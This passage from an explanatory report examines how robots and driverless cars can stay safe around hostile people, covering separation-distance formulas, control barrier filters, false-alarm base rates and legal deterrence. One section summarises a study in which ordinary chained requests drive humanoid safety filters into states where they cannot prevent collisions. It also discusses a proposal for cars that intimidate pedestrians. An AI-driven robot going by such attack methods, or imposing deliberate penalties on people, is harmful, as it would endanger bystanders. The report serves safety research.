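where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the masses of the robot and the body that take part in the impact. With invented values of 200 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre, 5 kg and 20 kg, the limit is 0.63 metres a second. That is enough for a handshake, but far too slow for a proper punch. If the robot carries a heavy load and $m_r$ rises to 50 kg, the limit drops to 0.33.

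The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, includes force and pressure limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the limits cover 29 regions of the body. The standard distinguishes a blow, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, where it can't.

Hardware can provide some of the same protection. Sinha and colleagues point out that soft materials and mechanically safe designs reduce the harm when control fails, which they expect to happen sometimes. An attacker's movements can't make a padded arm harder, but even a slow, padded arm can injure someone if it is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil.

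### The distance at which a robot must stop

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that deals with complete robot installations, puts its separation-distance rule in a binding annex. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the formulas moved there from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the specification's formula as

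$$S_p=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed. $T_r$ is the time the robot takes to react, $T_s$ the time it takes to brake, and $S_s$ the distance it covers while braking. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensing area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

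Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 metre a second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, so it needs 0.4 seconds to stop.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
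| Margin for reach and measurement errors | Assumed | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is 1.09 metres away.

Published separation distances vary widely. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives 1.17 metres for its robot, while *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives only 0.35 metres. The second study assumes that people approach at 0.8 metres a second. At 1.6 metres a second, the same robot would need 0.53 metres.

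A slower robot can work closer to people because it needs less time and distance to brake. ISO 10218 sets the maximum for "reduced speed" at 0.25 metres a second. If the arm in the example slows to that speed and brakes equally hard, the distance it must keep from people falls to 0.51 metres. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot that slows steadily as someone crosses an outer warning field and stops when they enter an inner protective one.

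The laser scanner in that study measures only how close somebody is, so its reading doesn't depend on whether they are offering a handshake, throwing a punch or wiggling a shoulder. A robot with such a scanner would stop before hitting the exhibition visitor, however its movement-recognition model had interpreted the wiggle. This is the strongest argument for keeping the protective stop separate from that model.

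### How the same rule lets anyone halt the machine

An attacker can halt such a robot just by standing close to it, as people have done with robotaxis. An intruder could do this to a robot guard that has this kind of stop. If the system doesn't measure a person's speed, the rule is to assume they are walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, even if they are standing still.

Measuring the person's speed would help a little. If the system in the example could detect that the person was standing still, the robot could keep working with them as close as 0.45 metres. But an attacker can step closer, or sway forwards whenever the robot starts to move.

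How much time the robot loses depends on how it restarts. Suppose someone steps into the protective field for five seconds every ten minutes. A robot that restarts automatically when they leave loses 30 seconds an hour, or less than 1% of its time. If a member of staff has to reset it, and this takes two minutes, it loses 12.5 minutes an hour, or 21%. Automatic restart reduces the lost time, but it would be dangerous if the sensor had stopped detecting a person who was still in the field.

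In a factory, fences and locked doors keep most attackers away from the robot. ISO wrote its standard for workplaces like this, which exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people near the robot are working adults. The standard doesn't apply to law enforcement robots, consumer products, or service robots that the public can approach. Designers of delivery robots and exhibition robots can still use the distance rule, but they can't rely on a fence to keep attackers away.

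Stopping is also more dangerous for a humanoid than for an arm fixed to the floor, because a humanoid has to keep its balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance controller and the phase of its stride. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which increases the speed at which they meet. The paper gives a distance based on the longest measured stopping time, but doesn't claim the distance is certified as safe. Bao and colleagues warn that an emergency stop can itself make a humanoid fall or collide with something. A person who keeps triggering stops could therefore cause an injury as well as a delay.

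### Control barrier functions

Instead of stopping the robot, a safety filter can look for a safe action close to the one it had planned. One common type uses a control barrier function, a number $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the state $x$ is safe. It could be the distance to the nearest person minus the minimum distance allowed. The filter accepts an action $u$ only if

$$L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u\ \ge\ -\gamma h(x).$$

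The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Its first term covers changes the action doesn't cause, including those from the person's movement, and its second term covers the action's effect. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. The filter picks the action closest to the plan among those that satisfy the inequality.

With $\gamma=2$ per second, a robot half a metre outside the minimum distance may let the gap shrink by at most 1 metre a second, and a robot 10 centimetres outside it by at most 0.2 metres a second. The robot slows down as it gets closer, and in theory never crosses that distance.

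This works only if the robot can always satisfy the inequality, and the person controls part of the left side. If someone half a metre outside the minimum distance rushes towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the robot must retreat at 0.6 metres a second or more. A robot with a wall behind it may have no action that satisfies the inequality.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) tested filters of this kind on an industrial arm. The filter predicts 500 times a second how close the robot and the person would get if the robot braked now, assuming that the person's acceleration stays constant during the braking. If it can't find a safe action, it brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow.

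In a test with a live person, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards them, because they moved too fast for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin for such cases. The paper concludes that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee evidently depends on people moving roughly as predicted. An attacker who wanted contact would look for moments when the arm couldn't reverse in time, though the attacker would usually be the person hit.

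Filters that make a robot retreat from people also let people steer it. Parma and colleagues tested two filters in simulation, one of which put no limit on how far the robot arm could swing aside. With that filter, the arm reached only 63% of the points on its route, and its evasive movements took it into the operator's workspace. The researchers warn that such detours could make the arm hit fixed equipment. Someone who knows that a robot backs away from people could approach from the side that sends it towards a shelf or another person, much as Colledanchise's thieves use boxes to choose a robot's route.

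Their other filter slows the arm instead, keeping it close to its planned path. With this filter, the arm reached 93% of the points. The filter cut the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on the real arm. It leaves an attacker less room to steer the robot, but they can still slow it down.

### Planning for the worst movement

Designers can also plan for the most dangerous movement a person could make, without predicting which movement they will make. If the person is at $p_0$ and can move no faster than $v_{\max}$, then after time $t$ they must be somewhere in the set

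$$H(t)=\{p:\|p-p_0\|\le v_{\max}t\}.$$

The robot takes a step only if it could then brake to a stop without entering the space a person could reach. Calculating where people and machines could end up is called reachability analysis. Sinha and colleagues list it with control barrier functions among the methods that give strong assurances of physical safety. A misleading gesture can't defeat it, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the person intends. It can't prevent all contact, since anyone can walk into a stationary machine.

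The separation distance is a simple version of this, with $v_{\max}$ set to walking pace. But an attacker who runs at 5 metres a second covers 2 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the robot in the example needs to stop, which is nearly twice the separation distance.

A robot that allows for people running needs more clear space around it, and will have that space less often. The table uses a version of the distance rule from *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), in which braking time depends on the robot's speed. The last column assumes that people are scattered at random, with an average of one person per 10 square metres. The chance that nobody is within a distance $S$ is then $e^{-0.1\pi S^2}$.

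| Robot's speed | Person's assumed speed | Distance needed | Chance that nobody is that close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0 m/s | 0.45 m | 94% |
| 1 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.09 m | 69% |
| 1 m/s | 5 m/s | 2.45 m | 15% |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 0.51 m | 92% |
| 0.25 m/s | 5 m/s | 1.11 m | 68% |

A robot that allows for runners could travel at 1 metre a second only 15% of the time. At a quarter of that speed it could move 68% of the time, but its deliveries would take four times as long even without stops.

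Parma and colleagues measured a similar drawback for an industrial arm. They compared their two filters with a standard controller, which assumes a person approaches at a steady 1.6 metres a second and comes closest only after the robot has fully stopped. They tested all three with the same recorded human movements in a 15,000-second simulation (a little over four hours).

| Controller | Laps completed | Points reached | Average time per lap |
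|---|---|---|---|
| Standard separation rule | 41 | 100% | 366 seconds |
| Filter that keeps to the path | 789 | 93% | 19 seconds |
| Filter with free evasive movements | 994 | 63% | 15 seconds |

The robot lost nearly all its productivity under the standard rule, although no one in the experiment was trying to stop it. It reportedly completed 19 times as many laps with the filter that keeps to the path as with the standard controller, but that gap may be exaggerated. The robot averaged 81% of normal speed with the filter and 15% with the standard controller, which would suggest only about five times as many laps. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

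Designers have to decide how hostile a person to plan for. For a robot behind a fence, they can reasonably assume that people move at walking pace. On a pavement, a robot designed on that assumption may not stop in time for someone who runs, but planning for runners makes it so hesitant that an attacker would hardly need to do anything to disrupt it.

### Requests that defeat a humanoid's filter

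*Not an Accident* (Bao et al., October 2026) tested seven kinds of safety filter for humanoids, including control barrier functions. The attacker is a user who makes an ordinary request, such as asking a hospital robot to fetch a glass of water while it is delivering medicine. Each task is safe when done separately, but the extra one leaves the robot in a state from which the filter can't protect it when it returns to the first.

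The filters require the robot to move out of danger at a minimum rate that depends on the developer's settings. If the rate is too low, an arm that is already moving fast can hit an obstacle before it reverses direction, even though the filter is working as designed. If the rate is too high, the motors can't achieve it and the filter finds no permitted action. In one example, raising the rate blocked the attack, but raising it further let the attack succeed again. The safe range was narrow, and it changes with the task and the obstacles. The filters also consider only the next control step, so they can choose an action that is safe now but leaves the robot with no safe action later.

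In simulations with a single obstacle, the researchers found working attacks against all seven filters. They then repeated one randomly chosen attack per filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid and report the same kinds of failure. For safety and accuracy, they used only the robot's upper body and a stationary obstacle.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many attacks its search program finds compared with random search. The figure is three times as many in the abstract but 1.86 times as many in the introduction. The results support the lower figure, with 3,277 attacks for the program and 1,760 for random search. The number of scenarios also differs, with 35 in the text and 40 in the results table. The table's success rates, 65.5% for the program and 35.2% for random search, are consistent with 40 scenarios of 125 trials each.

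The 35.2% may matter more than the comparison, because it means more than a third of randomly chosen extra goals worked. But the researchers had picked scenarios in which they already knew of an attack, so neither percentage measures how often a robot in ordinary use would be vulnerable, which they say they can't estimate. In the single-obstacle simulations, the smallest distance they report for the original task was under 3 millimetres for every filter, so at least some of these tasks nearly ended in a collision without any attacker.

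The attacker must also know the filter and its settings, where the obstacles are, and what the robot will do next. Bao and colleagues suggest that someone could learn much of this by studying an identical robot. They say manufacturers do not yet include these filters in humanoids' default configurations, and they plan to help the filters' developers warn anyone who may already be using them. Some of the researchers helped develop several of the filters, so the failures are less likely to come from using them incorrectly.

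This attacker uses requests, not movements, but a filter's effectiveness probably depends on the robot's state in motion attacks too, since a person who makes a robot reach, turn or back away changes that state. In one of the simulated attacks, the filter had no allowable action left when the part of the arm closest to the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow. Someone walking around a robot could cause a similar change. Bao and colleagues didn't test this, and a person who tried it would often be the obstacle that the robot hits.

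Their most practical remedy is for the robot to refuse new requests once it has scheduled its tasks. That wouldn't help against movement, because a robot can't refuse to let someone walk past. They also propose filter settings that adapt to the task and surroundings, and an emergency stop designed to halt a humanoid without making it fall. The remedy most relevant to motion attacks is a filter that checks whether a safe action will still exist later, which they describe as an open research problem. Parma and colleagues' filters partly do this by predicting a whole braking movement, but a fast enough person could still outrun them.

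## How can an agent or its operator respond to a hostile person without endangering others?

Any rule that makes an agent give way less to attackers also makes it give way less to innocent people who look the same. For the first few seconds, a man who stands in front of a self-driving car to trap its passenger looks like a man who has stopped to pick up his keys, so a car programmed to edge forward at people who block it will do so to both. A good response therefore has to do little harm when the agent mistakes an innocent person for an attacker. Because hostile people are rare, the people it judges hostile will usually be innocent.

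### Why most alarms would be false

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 is hostile. A detector catches 95% of hostile encounters and raises a false alarm in 1% of innocent ones. A million encounters would then look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

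Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. If $\pi$ is the share of encounters that are hostile, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+a(1-\pi)}.$$

Catching every attacker would barely change this, because it would add only 5 real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be as low as about 1 in 10,500 innocent encounters.

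If the car responded to every alarm by yielding less, and this were equally dangerous to everyone in front of it, innocent people would suffer 99% of the resulting injuries. Their share could be higher, since an attacker, unlike a child chasing a ball, is probably watching the car.

More evidence helps if it is independent. If a second detector had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, 47% of the encounters that set off both would be hostile. But two programs that analyze the same posture will often make the same mistake. A passenger's call for help is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how software interprets the person outside.

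### Moving away before trouble starts

A delivery robot that mistakes a family for vandals and takes a detour loses perhaps a minute. Because the delay is so short, avoidance is one of the few responses that are practical when 99% of alarms are false.

Dražen Brščić and colleagues developed an avoidance system after children kept bothering their robot in a shopping complex in Osaka. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes their 2015 study. The robot, a remotely operated Robovie 2, politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and went the other way if they didn't. Groups of unsupervised children deliberately blocked it. Some then hit and kicked it, and one called it an "idiot" eight times.

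The researchers built a statistical model of the abuse, which happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. The robot uses the model to estimate the probability of abuse from how long an interaction has lasted, how crowded the area is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk is high, it heads for a taller person or a busier area, where an adult can step in. The researchers report that this reduced abuse in the mall.

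The robot doesn't have to decide whether a particular child means harm, and it never becomes less careful around people. But height is a crude stand-in for age, so the robot may treat a short adult or a wheelchair user as a child. One detour does them little harm, but a robot meant to serve shoppers shouldn't keep turning away from the same people.

Adults are also less reliable protectors than the method assumes. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a study in which a robot and a human offered people gifts, several young adults stole from the robot or touched it aggressively, but nobody did this to the human. Another 388 people ignored the robot completely, compared with 17 who ignored the human. This is a reason to doubt that the nearest adult will help, although ignoring a gift is not the same as ignoring an attack. When a man attacked a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026, some bystanders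 cheered him on.

Having the robot plead with its attackers may not work either. When another team interviewed children who had abused the robot in Osaka, 74% described it as human-like. Half believed that their behaviour was stressful or painful for it, so hearing that it hurt would have told them nothing new. *Too good to be true* warns that asking people to stop may even encourage them, if they find the robot's protests funny.

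The escape rule is also predictable. Anyone who knows that the robot flees from short people towards tall ones could use a group of children to send it to a waiting thief, much as Colledanchise's hypothetical thieves do with boxes. Cars have even fewer ways to escape because they have to stay on the road. Their operators could route them around streets with recent trouble, but innocent people who live there would lose the service.

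### Expecting the person to step aside

Some robots retreat further than necessary because their software assumes that an approaching person will keep walking in a straight line. D'Orazio, Samavi and colleagues (2025), in *SM2ITH*, replaced this assumption in a controller for wheeled robots with arms. Their controller assumes that people also try to avoid collisions. In simplified form, it predicts that a person who wants to move at velocity $v_{\text{des}}$ will choose

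$$\hat v=\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal C}\|z-v_{\text{des}}\|^2,$$

which is the closest velocity in the set $\mathcal C$ of velocities that avoid a collision. This set depends on what the robot does, so the controller plans the robot's path and predicts the person's response together. It also uses a control barrier function to limit how quickly the robot approaches the person's predicted position.

To test the SM2ITH controller against a hostile person, researchers had someone walk straight at a Stretch 3 robot to force it back. They compared SM2ITH with a controller that predicted people would continue in a straight line. At first, both controllers planned to back away. As the person got closer, the comparison controller still planned to retreat, while SM2ITH planned a route to the robot's target on which the robot and the person would avoid each other and both keep going.

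For this test, D'Orazio and colleagues show snapshots of the plans but report no success rates or distances. They got people's positions from a motion capture system installed in the room, which a robot on a pavement wouldn't have.

A bigger problem is that the controller predicts that the person will adapt, and a determined attacker won't. If the attacker keeps coming, the barrier function uses a wrong predicted position. Because the controller keeps updating its plan, the robot would probably retreat again, which is what the attacker wanted. Stretch 3 can't outrun the attacker either, since it moves at no more than 0.3 metres a second. The method should work better against people who are only testing the robot and will step aside if it keeps going.

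Encouragingly, SM2ITH doesn't seem to make robots more intrusive to ordinary people. In 80 other runs, robots fetched and placed objects while one or two people crossed the room. The controller that assumed people walk in straight lines strayed furthest from the best route. The one that made no predictions kept closer to the route but, on the larger of the two robots, spent longer within 45 centimetres of people. SM2ITH struck a balance between the two. On the smaller robot, Stretch 3, the three controllers did not differ significantly in how close they came to people. However, the people in these runs were following instructions, and none was a child running around.

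### Replacing a rare collision with frequent mild penalties

Camara and colleagues point out that human drivers discourage people from stepping out by driving in ways that suggest a threat. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) consider how a driverless car could do the same. In their version of the game of chicken, a car that always yields may never get through a busy area. If it occasionally refuses to yield, some pedestrians will let it pass, but sooner or later it will hit someone. Camara and Fox call this undesirable and unethical, and propose replacing the rare collisions with milder penalties that the car imposes much more often.

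As with a fine, a pedestrian who weighs the penalty against the benefit of crossing first will wait if $sf>b$, where $s$ is the probability of the penalty, $f$ its severity and $b$ the benefit. If $b=1$, a penalty of 1,000 imposed slightly more than once in 1,000 crossings deters such pedestrians as well as a penalty just above 1 imposed every time. But if 10,000 people step out anyway because they are children, are drunk or don't know the rule, a car hits about 10 of them under the severe penalty, while the mild one annoys all 10,000.

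The penalties under discussion include sounding the horn, spraying water and showing the offender's picture on a screen. Camara and Fox chose to explore another, in which the car makes pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by coming too close. They describe a zone in which the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way but the car can still stop, so the pedestrian has to trust it. For a car at speed $v$, the zone covers distances $D$ for which

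$$vt_c+\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}<D<vt_p+\frac{wv}{v_p}.$$

Here $t_c$ and $t_p$ are the reaction times of the car and the pedestrian, $\mu$ is the tyres' grip, $g$ is gravity, $w$ is the car's width, and $v_p$ is the pedestrian's walking speed. When the car moves at walking pace, the zone closely matches the distance people usually keep from strangers and acquaintances, which the anthropologist Edward Hall put at 1.2 to 3.6 metres.

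The formula also shows that this penalty would fall most heavily on the people least able to move out of the way, because they would spend longest in the zone where only the car can prevent a collision. Consider a car 1.8 metres wide that travels at 5 metres a second and reacts in 0.2 seconds, with a tyre grip of 0.7. For a pedestrian who reacts in one second and walks at 1.1 metres a second, the zone extends from 2.8 to 13 metres. For someone who walks at 0.5 metres a second, perhaps with a walking frame, it extends to 23 metres.

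The right strength for a penalty is hard to judge. In one of the researchers' laboratory games, people treated a collision as about as bad as losing three seconds, but in virtual reality they behaved as if avoiding a collision was worth almost any delay. Camara and Fox have turned a mobility scooter into a vehicle with a top speed of 15 km/h to study milder penalties, but they leave larger experiments with people to future work.

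Camara and Fox raise several objections to their own proposal. Engineers are supposed to make systems safe for the public, and there is almost no precedent for a civilian system that harms people on purpose. If a company programmed a car to hit someone occasionally, a death might count as premeditated, which could make it murder instead of manslaughter. The legal status of milder penalties is unclear. Camara and Fox compare them with the 2014 controversy over Facebook, which had shown some users negative news without their consent, a practice many people considered unethical.

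A car could also adjust its behaviour to each pedestrian, but recognising individuals would be subject to data protection law. Guessing how people will behave from their age, gender or clothing is a form of prejudice that may conflict with equality law.

These penalties also work better on impatient people than on hostile ones. A commuter who wants to save five seconds may wait to avoid being honked at. A horn won't drive away a man who is threatening to kill the passengers, and someone teasing the car may enjoy it. A designer could raise the penalty until it deterred hostile people too, but the car would impose the same penalty on everyone it mistook for them.

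### Noticing that a task is taking too long

Colledanchise's progress monitor raises an alarm if the robot hasn't reached its destination within a set time $T$, without checking whether anyone is hostile.

The choice of $T$ is a compromise between false alarms and slow responses. Suppose trip times are normally distributed, with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If $T$ is 26 minutes, about 2.3% of ordinary trips set off the alarm. If it is 29 minutes, only about 0.13% do, but thieves who start blocking the robot 10 minutes into a trip have 19 minutes before anyone is alerted. The operator could react sooner by checking whether the robot has come closer to its destination in the last two minutes, but a long wait at a crossing would then look like an attack.

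A timer is well suited to detecting denial of service, in which each stop looks correct by itself. With the 29-minute limit, it would catch most of the 10 to 15 minute delays that the retired professor in Philadelphia causes. Colledanchise also considers monitors that learn from examples of normal and failed behaviour, which people must label. Methods that work without labels perform far worse.

The robot then needs a safe way to respond to the alarm. Switching off the motors could be dangerous if the robot is a car on a motorway or a drone above a crowd. If the robot can't recover by itself, Colledanchise suggests that a control centre could send people or other robots to help it. He warns that this would bring false alarms and hoax calls. A hoax could be part of an attack if it draws staff away from the robot that thieves want. He also points out that recovery depends on being able to undo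 what has happened. A robot can turn round and leave an alley, but it can't take back a package after handing it to a thief.

Staff time also limits how many alarms an operator can check. If each of the 10,094 alarms in the earlier example took two minutes to check, staff would spend 336 hours on them, or about three and a half hours for each real attack. An operator might accept that workload to protect passengers, but probably wouldn't accept it to protect lunch deliveries.

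### Should an operator drive the car away?

Waymo protects passengers with locked doors, cameras and a support line, and passengers can also call the police. When the man in San Francisco attacked the Waymo carrying Doug Fulop, support staff stayed on the phone throughout, a spokesperson told Griffith. But the staff refused to direct the car away while the man was standing nearby. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away even if it might have hit him or another pedestrian.

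False alarms are much less of a problem here, because passengers can explain by phone what is happening and the car has cameras. Staff could be fairly sure the man was hostile, and the main question was whether the car could move without hurting anyone.

There is a good case for refusing to move the car. The man was trying to lift it, so it might have dragged him or run over his feet. A crowd had also gathered, and a remote worker watching through cameras may miss someone who has fallen beside a wheel. Passengers could also lie about an attack to make the car push through a protest. Most importantly, waiting has usually ended without serious harm. In the cases described earlier, the worst reported injury to a passenger was a possible cut from broken glass.

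One argument against keeping the car stopped is that locked doors protect passengers only while the windows hold. Fulop told Griffith that the man would eventually have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window. In another San Francisco attack, in May, two men smashed a car's windows with a passenger inside. The police reached Fulop only after his car had left. If it is publicly known that a car won't drive away while someone is close, attackers can also learn that they can hold it in place just by staying next to it.

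Let $p$ be the chance that a passenger is seriously injured if the car stays, and $r$ the chance that the car seriously injures someone outside if it moves. If all injuries count equally, the car should move when $r<p$. Some people would give less weight to an injury to the attacker, but the car could also injure bystanders.

The risk $r$ depends heavily on where people are. If a man is hitting a rear window and the road ahead is empty, the car might be able to pull away slowly without touching him, but not if he is standing in front of the car or holding on to it. A policy that forbids moving in either case ignores this large difference in risk. Waymo could let trained staff use the camera footage and the passengers' account to check that the path is clear, then approve a slow movement. Attackers might respond by always standing in front of the car, but those at the side could no longer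 keep it from leaving. SFist says that Waymo's software has become somewhat more assertive over the years, though the cars remain very cautious near crosswalks.

Recording is much less risky, and some passengers find the cameras reassuring. Footage can also help identify attackers later, but it doesn't get a passenger out of danger.

Calling for help can produce false alarms. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes how Los Angeles firefighters opened the door of a robotaxi to check on a passenger who had fallen asleep on his way home. A system that called the police whenever someone lingered beside a car would waste far more of emergency workers' time.

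### Fines and criminal charges

Legal action against an attacker doesn't require making the machine any less careful. A car has to react within seconds, but a prosecutor can take weeks to look at footage, interview witnesses and check whether the person has done the same thing before. A mistaken investigation can still harm an innocent person, but it doesn't put them at risk of being hit by the car.

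Ordinary criminal law covers threats, theft and damage, whether or not the car has a driver. The law is less clear about someone who only gets in the way, as the cases in Philadelphia and Denver showed.

A law that specifically banned obstructing driverless vehicles and robots could settle such cases, but it would have to be worded so that it didn't cover people who make a car stop by using a zebra crossing. Legislators could limit it to people who block a machine repeatedly or refuse to move after a warning, because both are easier to prove from a recording than the intent behind a single step.

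The threat of punishment deters someone only if the chance of being punished, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what they gain from the act ($sf>b$). If blocking a robot is worth $20 of amusement to someone and the fine is $500, the law deters them only if they think the chance of being fined is above 4%. The man who boxed in Waymos in Denver had little reason to expect a fine, since the company reported only a minority of the incidents to the police.

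The evidence for deterrence is limited. In the virtual street that Şahin and colleagues built, participants crossed much less often when a police officer stood nearby. But that officer could stop them on the spot, whereas under a law alone they would only risk punishment later. Punishment may even help a protester by bringing publicity, and the professor in Philadelphia plans to carry on despite her arrest.

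Authorities could make fines more certain by identifying people automatically. Camara and Fox mention reports that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to send fines to jaywalkers. A similar system on robots and cars might deter some attackers, but it would have to scan the faces of everyone the machines pass, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

Researchers could test whether a law against obstruction works by comparing how often people block machines before and after it takes effect, both where it applies and in similar cities without such a law. They would need operators' records, because police reports omit most incidents.
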